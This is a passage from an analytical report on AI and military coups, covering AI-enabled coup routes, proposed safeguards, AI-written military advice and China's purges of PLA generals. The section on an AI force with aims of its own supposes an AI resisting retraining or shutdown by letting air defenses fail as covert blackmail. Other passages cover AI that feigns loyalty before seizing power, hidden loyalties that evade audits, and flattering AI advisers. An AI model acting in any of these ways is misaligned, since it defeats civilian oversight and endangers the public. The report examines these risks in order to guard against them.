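Orbach accepts the general idea but thinks Singh dismisses beliefs too quickly. In July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents in the German army assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, so the coup failed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning toward the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. Also, seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, which may not be typical. The Strategy Bridge adds that one of the Ghanaian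 cases, a 1967 attempt, ended when mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than calculation.

These objections matter for AI because some officers will defend a government that seems to be losing. If officers only followed the likely winner, a democracy would lose little by replacing them with AI.

### Three ways AI could help a small group

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. It identifies three risk factors.

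One risk is **singular loyalty**, meaning that AI systems obey one person or small group above the law and the chain of command. This can happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robots during a crisis, while the head of state insists that they obey the commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority.

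An AI system with a **secret loyalty** appears to serve the institution that bought it but works for someone else. Forethought thinks a senior executive at an AI company is the person most likely to plant one. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could order it to hide the loyalty in the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the one after. The military might test its systems carefully and still find nothing, because the tampering took place years before it bought them.

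The last factor is **exclusive access**. A few executives or officials might have access to AI that is much better at planning or hacking than anyone else's. If they could use it to design and build weapons, they would not need the army to adopt AI.

Forethought describes four routes to power that use military AI, and a fifth that resembles an ordinary coup or a gradual removal of checks on a leader. In April 2025, it said that all three risk factors depended on AI much more capable than what existed then. Models have improved greatly since, but the routes still differ in how capable the AI would need to be.

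| Route | What the plotters do | What is still missing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Order openly loyal units to seize power | Units that can hold a capital without soldiers |
| Secret loyalty | Activate an allegiance hidden in AI that the military bought | The same units, and a hidden loyalty that survives expert audits |
| Hacking | Take over or disable many military systems at once | The same units, and a large lead over the defenders' AI |
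| Secret build-up | Build a private robot army | AI that can run weapons research and factories without people |
| Conventional coup | Use AI for strategy, surveillance, propaganda or deceiving officers | Little for modest help, much more for a decisive advantage |

Training a model to put one person's orders first requires no breakthrough, but there is no force of machines for it to command. Ukraine's drones can destroy a tank, but people fly most of them, and a drone cannot guard a television station or arrest a minister. A machine force may not have to do everything, though. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

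Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high". No such coup has ever happened, so the evidence is a chain of arguments and invented scenarios. The argument about singular loyalty seems the strongest, because it requires only that leaders want obedient forces and that a crisis allows them to get them. The secret build-up requires a series of technical advances that nobody outside the plot notices in time.

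### A president with AI units

In an army run by AI, the motive for a coup has to come from a president or an executive. That person might be ambitious, fear prosecution after leaving office, or sincerely believe that the country needs saving. There are no officers who resent a missed promotion or a lost war, or who expect the government to disband their regiment. A government that fears its own generals would have good reason to welcome this.

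The president's opportunity grows, however. Yoon Suk Yeol had to send his orders through people who stalled. A president with units loyal only to the president would not have to persuade anyone or worry about informers. The public's view of who has the right to rule would also matter less if the government had replaced its officials with AI. A strike like the one in 1920 works because the rulers need the strikers, and Forethought warns that AI workers might make strikes ineffective.

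Finer's four levels do not describe this case well, because the president is already in office and does not have to displace anyone. Political scientists call it a self-coup, in which a leader uses lawful command of the army to get rid of the legislature, the courts or the next election. The military never disobeys, so a theory of military disobedience explains little about it.

The president would still depend on other people, in this case whoever can retrain the units. If a company's executives had secretly trained the model to be loyal to them, they would have the opportunity that Finer attributed to generals, and the president might not find out until the units stopped obeying.

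### An AI force with aims of its own

The AI itself might want something its commanders do not. The closest equivalent to the corporate interests on Finer's list would be a wish to avoid retraining or shutdown, or to pursue a goal it had acquired by accident in training. There is little evidence of such aims in present models. Anthropic looked for them after its models broke into real computer systems in 2026, and found that the models were pursuing only their assigned task. This is weak evidence about future models, but for now the motive is largely theoretical.

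An AI-operated force would have about as much opportunity for a coup as a military can have, because civilians would depend on it permanently. Their dependence on a human army rises and falls, since wars end and governments usually stop using soldiers as police when a riot is over. If the human officers had retired and nobody had trained replacements, the government could not switch the AI off without disarming the country.

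An AI force would have hardly any claim to rule, so lower levels of intervention, such as blackmail, would suit it better than a coup. It could let the air defenses fail until ministers dropped a plan to retrain it. The ministers might not even recognize this as blackmail, because the force would not have to state its demands as human officers do. If it had learned which decisions its breakdowns tended to delay, it could get its way while everyone thought the software was unreliable.

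Forethought notes that a leader might seize power in a coup using AI that only pretends to be loyal, then lose that power to the AI. Even someone planning a coup therefore has a selfish reason to care whether AI does what people intend.

### When every copy decides alike

In Singh's account of coups, each officer has to guess what the others will do. Identical copies of an AI model would mostly make the same decision, so a force made up of them would probably join or refuse a coup as a whole.

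Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of informing the government. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody informs is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If the plot instead uses 20 copies of a model that share one disposition, and there is a 10 percent chance that this disposition is to inform, the chance that nobody informs is 90 percent. Different inputs and randomness in the model's output would restore some independence, but a plotter could send every unit the same false briefing, and an operator can usually turn the randomness down.

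Plotters with a private copy of the model could also rehearse, trying thousands of versions of an order until one worked. Sounding out colleagues is one of the most dangerous parts of a human conspiracy, because a general cannot ask a colonel about a hypothetical coup and then erase the conversation. Governments can test the model the same way in advance, and Forethought wants several independent groups to do so across a very wide range of scenarios. But the testers would have to find every wording that works, because a plotter could use any one they missed.

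Long before machines replace soldiers, a shared AI adviser could help human plotters coordinate. In another Forethought scenario, most of a military relies on the same system for strategic advice. Senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. The message serves the same purpose as the radio broadcast in Singh's theory, but is more persuasive.

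Rebels in Turkey captured a major television station in 2016, but President Recep Tayyip Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer settle a coup in a country with so many channels. An AI adviser that every officer consulted would again give plotters a single channel that reaches everyone, at least inside the army, and an insider who ran the system might not need to hack it. Of the possible routes to a coup, this is the closest to existing practice, because more than 100,000 Americans now use Maven, the Pentagon's AI system. They can still contact each other by phone, however.

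### Tanks and coups

Armies have replaced manpower with machines before, and coups seem to have become less likely where they did. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of armored vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers with coup attempts around the world from 1979 to 2019. The data had 6,153 observations, each covering one country in one year, and 155 included at least one attempt.

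In the model, a country without armored vehicles had a 3.5 percent chance of a coup attempt in a given year. The chance was 1.8 percent at about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, a ratio that a quarter of the observations exceeded, and about 0.6 percent at the highest ratio.

Choulis and colleagues prefer the explanation that tanks make a failure to coordinate more damaging. If part of the army resists, armored units may end up fighting each other in the capital, the outcome officers most want to avoid. In the numerical example above, doubling the loss from joining a failed coup raises the required confidence from 69 to 81 percent. Tanks are also easy to spot and block. The researchers also considered that tanks might make a coup easier by giving plotters more firepower, or might make officers less inclined to rebel, as Huntington supposed when he advised new democracies to "give them toys".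 The result held after controlling for military spending, including spending per soldier, which counts against Huntington's explanation.

The pattern held up in many statistical checks, but the data are observational and do not show what officers were thinking. Mechanization also adds little to coup forecasts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.822 with mechanization and 0.817 without, and in three of ten trials it did better without.

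There are stronger reasons not to apply the result to AI. The proposed mechanism depends on what the crews of armored vehicles and their commanders fear. Machines without crews can destroy one another without killing any comrades, so a plotter would have less reason to hold back. Small drones are also harder to spot than a column of tanks, and civilians cannot block them at the barracks gate. Finally, the measure used, vehicles per 100 soldiers, is undefined for a force with no ground soldiers.

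The study also leaves out the most likely cases. Choulis and colleagues count attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. This excludes a president who uses AI units against parliament, since the president is not trying to unseat the executive, and the head of an AI company, who is not part of the state. If AI made ordinary coups rarer and self-coups more common, these data would show only the decline in ordinary coups.

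### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to rebel

The civil-military problem that Feaver described in 1996 is also called the guardianship dilemma. It seems to imply that coups are most likely when a country is in danger, because that is when a ruler most needs a strong army.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this reasoning is flawed. Officers who overthrow a government must then face its enemies themselves. A stronger enemy makes taking power less attractive, so a serious threat can make an army more loyal. The paper cites two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises.

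This appears to contradict Finer, who thought that war gave the military opportunities to intervene. But the two claims may concern different levels of intervention. In wartime, generals can get much of what they want through influence, and they have good reason not to want to govern. American commanders in the Second World War gained a great deal of power without threatening the civilian government.

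How much of this applies to AI forces depends on who is plotting. A president who stages a self-coup was already responsible for the war. Human plotters also risk splitting or demoralizing the army just when the enemy attacks, but identical machines would not split. An AI force with its own aims might keep fighting for the state because it feared that a foreign enemy would destroy it. It would not have that reason if it expected the enemy to leave it running.

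Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing, as when a crowd storms the palace and the army stays in its barracks. Dictators have to worry about this even if their generals have no wish to govern. AI soldiers loyal only to the dictator would eliminate this risk, which is dangerous for everyone else because it removes a check on the dictator's power.

### Rival forces and other safeguards

Rulers have often protected themselves from coups by keeping a second armed force that could fight the regular army. Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard, for example, had better equipment than Iraq's regular army. Choulis and colleagues note that dividing an army may lower the risk of a coup but makes the army worse at fighting. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that rival forces make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke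 the regular army into attempting a coup.

AI units would not resent a rival, so that last drawback might disappear. Forethought proposes that militaries buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could corrupt enough of them to stage a coup. It adds that if all the suppliers used AI from the same company to design their systems, that company could still corrupt all of them. Few companies can build the most capable models, and they train them on much of the same text, so separately built models may also make the same mistakes, even if no one has corrupted them.

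A rival force protects against a coup only if it will intervene. A human regiment can see tanks outside parliament and decide to defend parliament. An AI force could do the same only if it were allowed to decide for itself to attack another part of its own military. If its judgment were mistaken or manipulated, it could start the fighting it was supposed to prevent. Fear of killing comrades has kept many coups short, but that restraint would be missing if neither side had crews to lose. A safer version would let the rival system watch, raise the alarm and refuse to help the coup, and leave the decision to attack to people.

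Having several suppliers also gives no protection against a president who commands all of their products. Guarding against that requires a divided command. Forethought suggests either putting different units under different officers, so that anyone directing a large force has to go through human subordinates, or requiring several people to approve an order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The first arrangement brings back part of the officer corps. The second would be slow in an emergency, and a president who appointed all the approvers might easily get their consent.

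Its other proposals are more technical. Developers would train AI to follow the law and let outside auditors examine a model's internal workings and training data for hidden loyalties. They would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, so that anyone could later check whether the weights had been changed. A matching fingerprint would show that the model is the one the auditors approved, but the auditors could still have missed a hidden loyalty.

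Forethought more tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave a human army to deal with any human uprising. This would protect a parliament well, but the country would have to keep a human army large enough to do that, and that army could stage its own coup.

It also suggests a remote off-switch that works without the model's cooperation. Whoever held the switch could stop a coup, or start one by turning off every unit except their own.

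## Civilian leaders and military advice written by AI

Even an obedient military can get its way, because civilian leaders learn most of what they know about a war from officers. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the political scientist Eliot Cohen argued that leaders should therefore question officers about every part of a war, including how they fight it, and overrule them if the answers are poor. He called this an unequal dialogue, since both sides argue frankly but the civilians make the final decision.

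AI can affect the dialogue between civilian leaders and the military long before it commands any units. If a model drafted a general's briefing, a minister who questions the general about it may in effect be questioning the model's output.

### Why civilians should interfere

Cohen opposed what he called the "normal theory", which is essentially Huntington's objective control. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Command Performances* (2003), he wrote that the conversation between civilian leaders and officers should cover "not only ends and policies, but ways and means", and that civilian opinion should dominate it but usually not dictate.

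One reason is that technical details can have large political effects. Another is that officers disagree. In PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*, Cohen gave the example of "Window", a British method of confusing German radar during the Second World War. Bomber commanders wanted to use it over Germany to reduce their losses, but air defense commanders objected that the Germans would copy it and use it against British cities. The Royal Air Force could not settle the matter, so the decision went to the prime minister, Winston Churchill.

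Besides Churchill, the book's models are Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau of France and David Ben-Gurion of Israel. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command*, all four tolerated and even promoted men who disagreed with them.

### Churchill and the invasion exercise

In January 1941 the British army rehearsed its defense against a German invasion in an exercise called Victor. The exercise assumed that five German divisions would land on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition and all be in action within 48 hours. Cohen (2016), in *Military Commanders Part 2*, describes Churchill's response to this gloomy scenario.

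On March 30 Churchill asked how many ships had carried the five divisions, how much ammunition they had brought, what losses the exercise had assigned them, and whether German fighters had protected the landing. He also told the same officers to plan a British landing of the same size on the French coast, assuming German naval superiority in the Channel. If they thought that was impossible, they would have to explain why the Germans could do it.

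General Alan Brooke, who had run the exercise, replied on April 7. He had assumed that the Germans would lose 10 percent of their force in the crossing and another 5 to 10 percent on landing, and would use fuel and food they captured in Britain. Churchill then asked why the exercise had the Germans flying 1,500 fighter sorties in its last two days and the British only 432, although the Germans had farther to fly. He also asked Brooke why he assumed they would capture so much fuel. Brooke kept replying until mid-May but never answered the question about fuel.

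The answers mattered because the government was deciding whether to send tanks to the Middle East or keep them at home in case of invasion. Several military advisers opposed sending them, including the head of the army, Sir John Dill, whom Brooke later replaced. Churchill sent them anyway, and the convoy delivered about 250 tanks and lost one ship.

Churchill's questions exposed an assumption the staff could not defend, which is better evidence for Cohen's theory than the convoy's success. The convoy could have succeeded even if Churchill had misjudged the risk of invasion.

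### Whether it takes a Churchill

Reason's review objects that great leaders are rare, so their performance is a poor guide to how mediocre ones should behave. Adolf Hitler also interfered in operations, and in July 1941 he diverted two tank groups from the advance on Moscow, which gave the Soviet army time to regroup. The review argues that, apart from the fact that Lincoln won, Cohen offers no general rule to explain why Lincoln's interference was right and Hitler's was wrong.

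Cohen replied on PBS that Lincoln had almost no military experience and mostly asked basic questions, such as what the army was trying to do and how. An average politician could ask those too. But even Churchill's interference had critics. In September 1944 Brooke called Churchill a "public menace" in his diary, although he also thought England would have been lost without him (Cohen 2014).

Cohen's defenders could also point to how leaders treat disagreement, which can be seen before anyone knows who will win. Churchill promoted Brooke, who argued with him, while Hitler dismissed many generals who did the same. The theory would then depend less on genius and more on having advisers who are willing to argue.

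### Shinseki's estimate

On February 25, 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, how many troops the operation would need. Shinseki said several hundred thousand, citing Iraq's size and ethnic tensions (Giggenheim, 2003, *Occupying force in Iraq could be in hundreds of thousands*). Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called the estimate "wildly off the mark" (Schmitt, 2003, *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*). The United States eventually assigned 148,000 troops to the job, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and struggled to keep order.

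Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, uses this exchange to argue that AI would shift power toward the military. Shinseki's number came from experience, so Wolfowitz could treat it as one man's opinion. If Shinseki had presented an analysis of past occupations by an AI system known for good predictions, Wolfowitz would have had the same right to reject it, but doing so would have been much riskier. Echevarria expects politicians in that position to defer quietly. The analysis would only have to be consistently better than human judgment.

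Presidents already worry about contradicting generals. *Bargaining with Military* (Payne, 2023) describes how George W. Bush and Barack Obama tried to avoid the political penalty for seeming to oppose the military over Iraq, sometimes by deferring to it on broad strategy.

Echevarria predicts that civilians would respond by buying their own AI analysis. Each side would try to outdo the other, and the company with the best record would charge a great deal for its opinion. It would become a third party in the dialogue and might not side with the civilians. Echevarria calls the essay speculative, and it concerns AI that helps officers rather than replacing them. An AI-operated force would have few officers to gain the influence, so more of it might go to the supplier.

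Iraq also shows why some military questions would remain open to argument. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) collects other prewar estimates of the occupation force, most of them around 100,000, and describes them as guesses based on experience. Shinseki was extrapolating from peacekeeping in the Balkans, a baseline that would imply about 450,000 troops for Iraq. Wolfowitz had just seen a small force apparently succeed in Afghanistan. An AI system would also have to decide whether Iraq was more like the Balkans or Afghanistan.

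More fundamentally, nobody had planned the occupation in detail, so nobody had specified what the troops were supposed to do. A model could estimate the force needed to police every city, or to guard the oil fields and then leave. Choosing between those aims is a political decision, and a minister needs no military training to ask about it. Echevarria's argument is therefore more convincing for narrow questions with many precedents, such as how much fuel a division will use.

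Politicians don't always accept analysis either. Wolfowitz dismissed a 1999 Defense Department war game that had predicted a need for hundreds of thousands of troops, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But one war game is much weaker evidence than a long record of good forecasts.

### AI on the staff

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports on two exercises from July 2025 in which American officers used Donovan, an AI system supplied by Scale AI. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

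The first exercise was a war game at the US Army War College for officers learning to work on a theater army's staff. The organizers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start, because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources, which the players noticed half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

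In the second exercise, army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply follow Donovan's first recommendation, and settled on a far less aggressive policy. But the lead facilitator pointed out that Taiwan had never come up, either in their discussion or in Donovan's responses.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The second exercise does not support such a broad claim, because the human strategists missed Taiwan too, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4o. The first exercise is more worrying, because a better model would give officers more reason to defer to it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report scores or the number of participants, or compare the teams with similar teams that had no AI.

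*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students with minimal AI support took about five hours to analyze a mission and prepare a briefing, while two students with AI agents took two hours. That is roughly 70 hours of labor against 4. The AI briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the 14 students' briefing, or 90 percent if slides that relied on maps and diagrams were left out. Because the 14 students' briefing was the standard, this score could not show whether the AI had noticed something they missed.

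Practice at the Pentagon seems to have changed less. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) finds that action officers, who write papers and briefings for senior leaders, do essentially the same job as in 1956, even though GenAI.mil is widely used. Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, would let AI route tasks to the right office but considers analysis the riskiest step to automate. Canter argues that officers should frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI. The War College team had been steered toward doing that but still deferred to Donovan once it was available.

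### Churchill's questions to a model

A model would be easier to question than a general in some ways. Brooke took eight days to send his first reply, while a model could answer in seconds and rerun the exercise with different assumptions. It also would not resent the questions, whereas Dill was so hurt by Churchill's remarks about the army that he vowed never to serve with him again.

But Churchill learned something from Brooke's silence about the fuel, whereas a model will usually produce an answer, which may sound just as convincing if it is false. Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains who used AI to help write brigade orders during a training exercise, call this problem "hidden confidence" in their account for the Modern War Institute. Their AI tools misnamed units, invented control measures and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, all in polished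 prose. The staff caught the errors because its section chiefs checked the output.

In Weist and Kepley's experiment, the AI staff agent that turned the other agents' work into a briefing had no direct access to the original orders. If a commander had asked it why the enemy would capture so much fuel, it could have consulted only the other agents' summaries. A minister would need answers that trace each number to a document or measurement, and someone outside the system to check a sample of them.

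### Advice that pleases the minister

An AI adviser may also tell a minister what the minister wants to hear. Canter warns that models "designed to please and flatter their user" would worsen the existing problem of yes-men, but offers no figures. The purchasing chatbots that broke rules when a manager demanded it are only indirect evidence, because a flattering adviser would try to please the minister without being told to.

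Staffs may even build this tendency in deliberately. An American cavalry regiment created an AI persona called D6.1 to mirror its commander's expectations and way of making decisions, according to From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7*. The staff can consult it when the colonel is away. This could save time, but officers who test every idea on it may discard the ones the colonel would dislike, including some the colonel needs to hear.

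Flattery would be especially dangerous combined with the deference seen at the War College. Suppose a defense secretary hints that a small force will be enough. The model produces arguments for a small force, the staff trusts the model, and the secretary's own guess comes back looking like independent analysis.

AI makes flattery easier to detect. The secretary's office could give one copy of the model a note saying that the secretary favors a small force, and another copy a note saying the opposite. If the first recommended 100,000 troops and the second 250,000, and the gap persisted over many repetitions, the notes would account for the difference. This test wouldn't work on a human staff, because they would remember the first note when they read the second.

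### What stands behind an officer's advice

Questioning officers works partly because a general who gives bad advice may lose the minister's trust and colleagues' respect. A model's supplier has a commercial reputation to protect, but customers cannot always make it fix a fault. When the War College tried the AI tool Donovan in May 2025, the tool calculated unreliably, reasoned poorly about geography and failed to retain earlier exchanges. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) explains that Donovan did not improve because the program paying for the licenses could not fund improvements.

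Officers also disagree because they are responsible for different things, as the bomber and air defense commanders were. Their disagreement can also help civilians avoid unwelcome advice. General Tommy Franks, who led the planning of the Iraq invasion, wanted a light force, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld could reject Shinseki's estimate without rejecting Franks's plan. FPRI's *Dereliction of Duty Redux* (2007) reports the accusation that Franks was too deferential to Rumsfeld, while The American Interest accepts Franks's claim that the light force was his own idea.

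Copies of one model may argue for different plans if they are instructed to play different roles. But in Weist and Kepley's system, one agent combined the others' work into a single product. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the criticism that such coherent output can hide trade-offs that a human staff would bring out by arguing. A better design would show civilian leaders the agents' unresolved disagreements.

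Finally, officers can resign. Government Executive's *Stakes high in battle between Rumsfeld, generals* (2006) reports that Major General John Batiste, who had commanded a division in Iraq, turned down a promotion and retired so that he could criticize the conduct of the war. His sacrifice showed how seriously he took his objection, whereas a model can object in equally strong words without giving anything up.

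### Second opinions, dissent and past forecasts

Asking several models would help most if they made different mistakes, but buying from different vendors does not guarantee this, as with rival AI forces. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, and the agents on Palantir's platform at the staff college ran on what Weist and Kepley call "GPT-4.1 equivalents", so a second vendor's system may rely on the same developer's models. Agreement can mislead even when the advisers are separate. Most of the experts who guessed how many troops Iraq would need gave much lower numbers than Shinseki. A minister who took the average would have missed the most useful warning, so ministers should also see outlying answers and the reasons for them.

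Canter suggests an AI devil's advocate, and the brigade staff that Lajeunesse and colleagues describe used something similar. Its executive officer had an AI tool write hard questions, such as what would happen if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and put them to the human planners. The questions were useful because people who knew the plan had to answer them. An objection from a devil's advocate isn't evidence that a plan is bad, because it would also object to a good one. A minister therefore also needs someone who can check whether the objection is sound.

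Past forecasts could partly replace reputation if there were enough of them. Suppose a good system gets 80 percent of yes-or-no forecasts right and a mediocre one gets 60 percent. The mediocre system has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of getting at least 40 out of 50 right. A ministry could collect 50 forecasts about deliveries or fuel use in a few weeks, but major occupations are too rare to provide a similar record.

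Testing models on old wars would not solve this, because the training data of any model trained after 2003 probably includes accounts of what happened in Iraq. Rejected advice is also hard to score, since nobody knows whether several hundred thousand troops would have kept order there. And a supplier may replace a model before it has much of a track record.

A ministry could instead keep a small staff of human officers to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's. They would have reputations to protect and could resign, and they could tell the minister which of the model's assumptions looked wrong. But they would need experience to do this well, and officers now get much of it from the staff work that AI would take over.

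## China's purges and the use of AI to bypass officers

Cohen's advice to question officers is useful only if their answers are worth having. A leader who doubts that they are can bypass the officers by sending orders straight to the units or getting advice elsewhere. This used to require a separate staff, but AI could now do much of that staff's work. China's leader, Xi Jinping, may have more reason than most to use AI this way, because he has removed nearly all the generals at the top of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

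### Why leaders go around their officers

The most obvious reason for a leader to bypass officers is distrust of their loyalty or competence. Bypassing them is also faster, because an order that passes through several headquarters is delayed at each one. And some small actions carry such large political risks that a leader wants to decide on them personally. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Admiral George Anderson thought the navy should decide how to stop Soviet ships, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara questioned him about exactly how it would do so, because one clash at sea could have started a nuclear war.

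An officer who receives a list of targets without the reasons for it cannot suggest a better way to achieve the aim. Bypassed officers also get less practice in making decisions, and their subordinates learn to wait for orders from the capital. When a president telephones a battalion directly, the general in charge still has a post and can call back to object, but an AI-operated force might have no general who could do so.

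### Johnson's lunches and McNamara's analysts

President Lyndon Johnson chose many of the bombing targets in North Vietnam at Tuesday lunches with a few advisers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not attend regularly until late 1967. Johnson feared that bombing the wrong place would bring China into the war, as the American advance had in Korea in 1950. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had civilian analysts check the armed services' claims with statistics, and many officers resented the analysts.

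People still disagree about what went wrong. Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that civilian limits kept the bombing from succeeding. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster, then an army major, blamed Johnson and McNamara for deceiving the public and shutting out the Joint Chiefs, and the Chiefs for never telling the president plainly that his gradual approach would fail. Cohen thought there had been too little argument, since Johnson scrutinized bombing targets but hardly questioned General William Westmoreland's plan to wear down the enemy on the ground.

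McNamara's analysts had found a serious flaw in that plan. The enemy started most of the fighting, so it could limit its own losses by fighting less. Alain Enthoven, who ran the analysts' office, later complained that Washington had managed the war too little.

In 1972, Richard Nixon gave commanders more freedom, and bombing helped to stop a North Vietnamese offensive. Sharp's defenders can cite this, but the offensive used tanks and artillery, which need a lot of fuel and ammunition, while the guerrillas of 1965 needed few outside supplies. The ground war also went badly, although civilians mostly let Westmoreland fight it his own way inside South Vietnam. The lack of argument therefore seems to have done more damage than the interference.

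### Two members left

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, and the party's Central Military Commission commands it. The commission normally has seven members. Xi chairs it, and he appointed the other six in 2022. Five of them have since fallen:

- **Li Shangfu**, the defense minister, lost his post in October 2023 and his party membership in 2024.
- **Miao Hua**, who ran political work in the armed forces, came under investigation in November 2024. The party expelled him in October 2025.
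- **He Weidong**, a vice chairman, was expelled at the same time.
- **Zhang Youxia**, the senior vice chairman, and **Liu Zhenli**, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, came under investigation in January 2026.

Zhang had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally and was one of the few senior officers with combat experience. The party expelled him and Liu on September 21. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) mentions only serious violations of discipline and law, but The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) lists further official accusations, including forming factions and taking exceptionally large sums.

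The surviving member, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. When party leaders met in October, they promoted him to the Politburo but left the commission's empty seats unfilled. The Associated Press's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) still described him as the commission's only member besides Xi.

Lower down, the purges have implicated more than 200 senior officers since Xi began his anti-corruption campaign, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. RSIS adds that the command system endures. Xi has begun to rebuild, and by August he had put newly promoted full generals in charge of key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild*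 (2026). In November, observers identified new regional commanders from their insignia and their seats at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

Xi's motives are uncertain. A review of officers' biographies in China Leadership Monitor found more support for the view that most purges target corruption, to prepare the army for combat by 2027. According to the same review, the purges have probably set that goal back. The official explanation for Zhang Youxia's fall is partly political. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a front-page commentary in the army's newspaper said he had disagreed with Xi about the pace of the build-up.

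The Communist Party's control of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is a form of subjective control, but many scholars have assumed that it includes something like Huntington's bargain. *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders 2026) describes this assumed bargain as a tacit deal in which the party gives the PLA some autonomy. If such a deal existed, it did not protect the generals who ran the PLA from being purged.

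### What the army has tried to buy

The main evidence that China might use AI to make up for weak officers comes from the PLA's procurement requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 unclassified requests for AI-related products that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests, then read a large share of them. Some were for software that would predict social unrest from news and social media, or help commanders plan a response to major events. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a way to score people by the dangerous websites they had joined, though it was unclear whether these people were the PLA's own personnel.

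In March the same three researchers concluded more broadly, in the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), that Chinese leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command. They wrote that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI decision support as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps", and warned that relying too much on such software could lead China to misread an opponent's signals.

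The requests show what the PLA wants more clearly than why it wants it. Militaries that have not been purged buy similar software, as the Pentagon did with Maven. The PLA wrote the requests, so they do not show that Xi is bypassing his officers. Most of the removals from the commission came later, so the requests cannot be a response to them. Still, the distrust of officers is older than the purges. Since about 2015, Chinese military writers have complained of officers with "five incapables", who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Decision-support software could help with most of these tasks.

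It is also unknown how much of this software works. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit its use of decision support. A fast recommendation does not help a local commander much if he needs permission to follow it.

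### Counting articles in the army's newspaper

The PLA's own newspaper, however, published 153 articles in 2025 stating that a human commander keeps the final authority over operations that use AI, up from 45 in 2018. The usual argument was that only a human can bear responsibility for war. These counts come from *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 articles that the People's Liberation Army Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026, then selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

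Lim searched the full texts for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often particular wording appeared, and an article that used the wording in an unexpected way could be misclassified.

Much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. The number of articles that mentioned AI rose from 967 to 2,513, while the share of them that affirmed the commander's authority rose only slightly, from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. This still supports Lim's point that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out that message.

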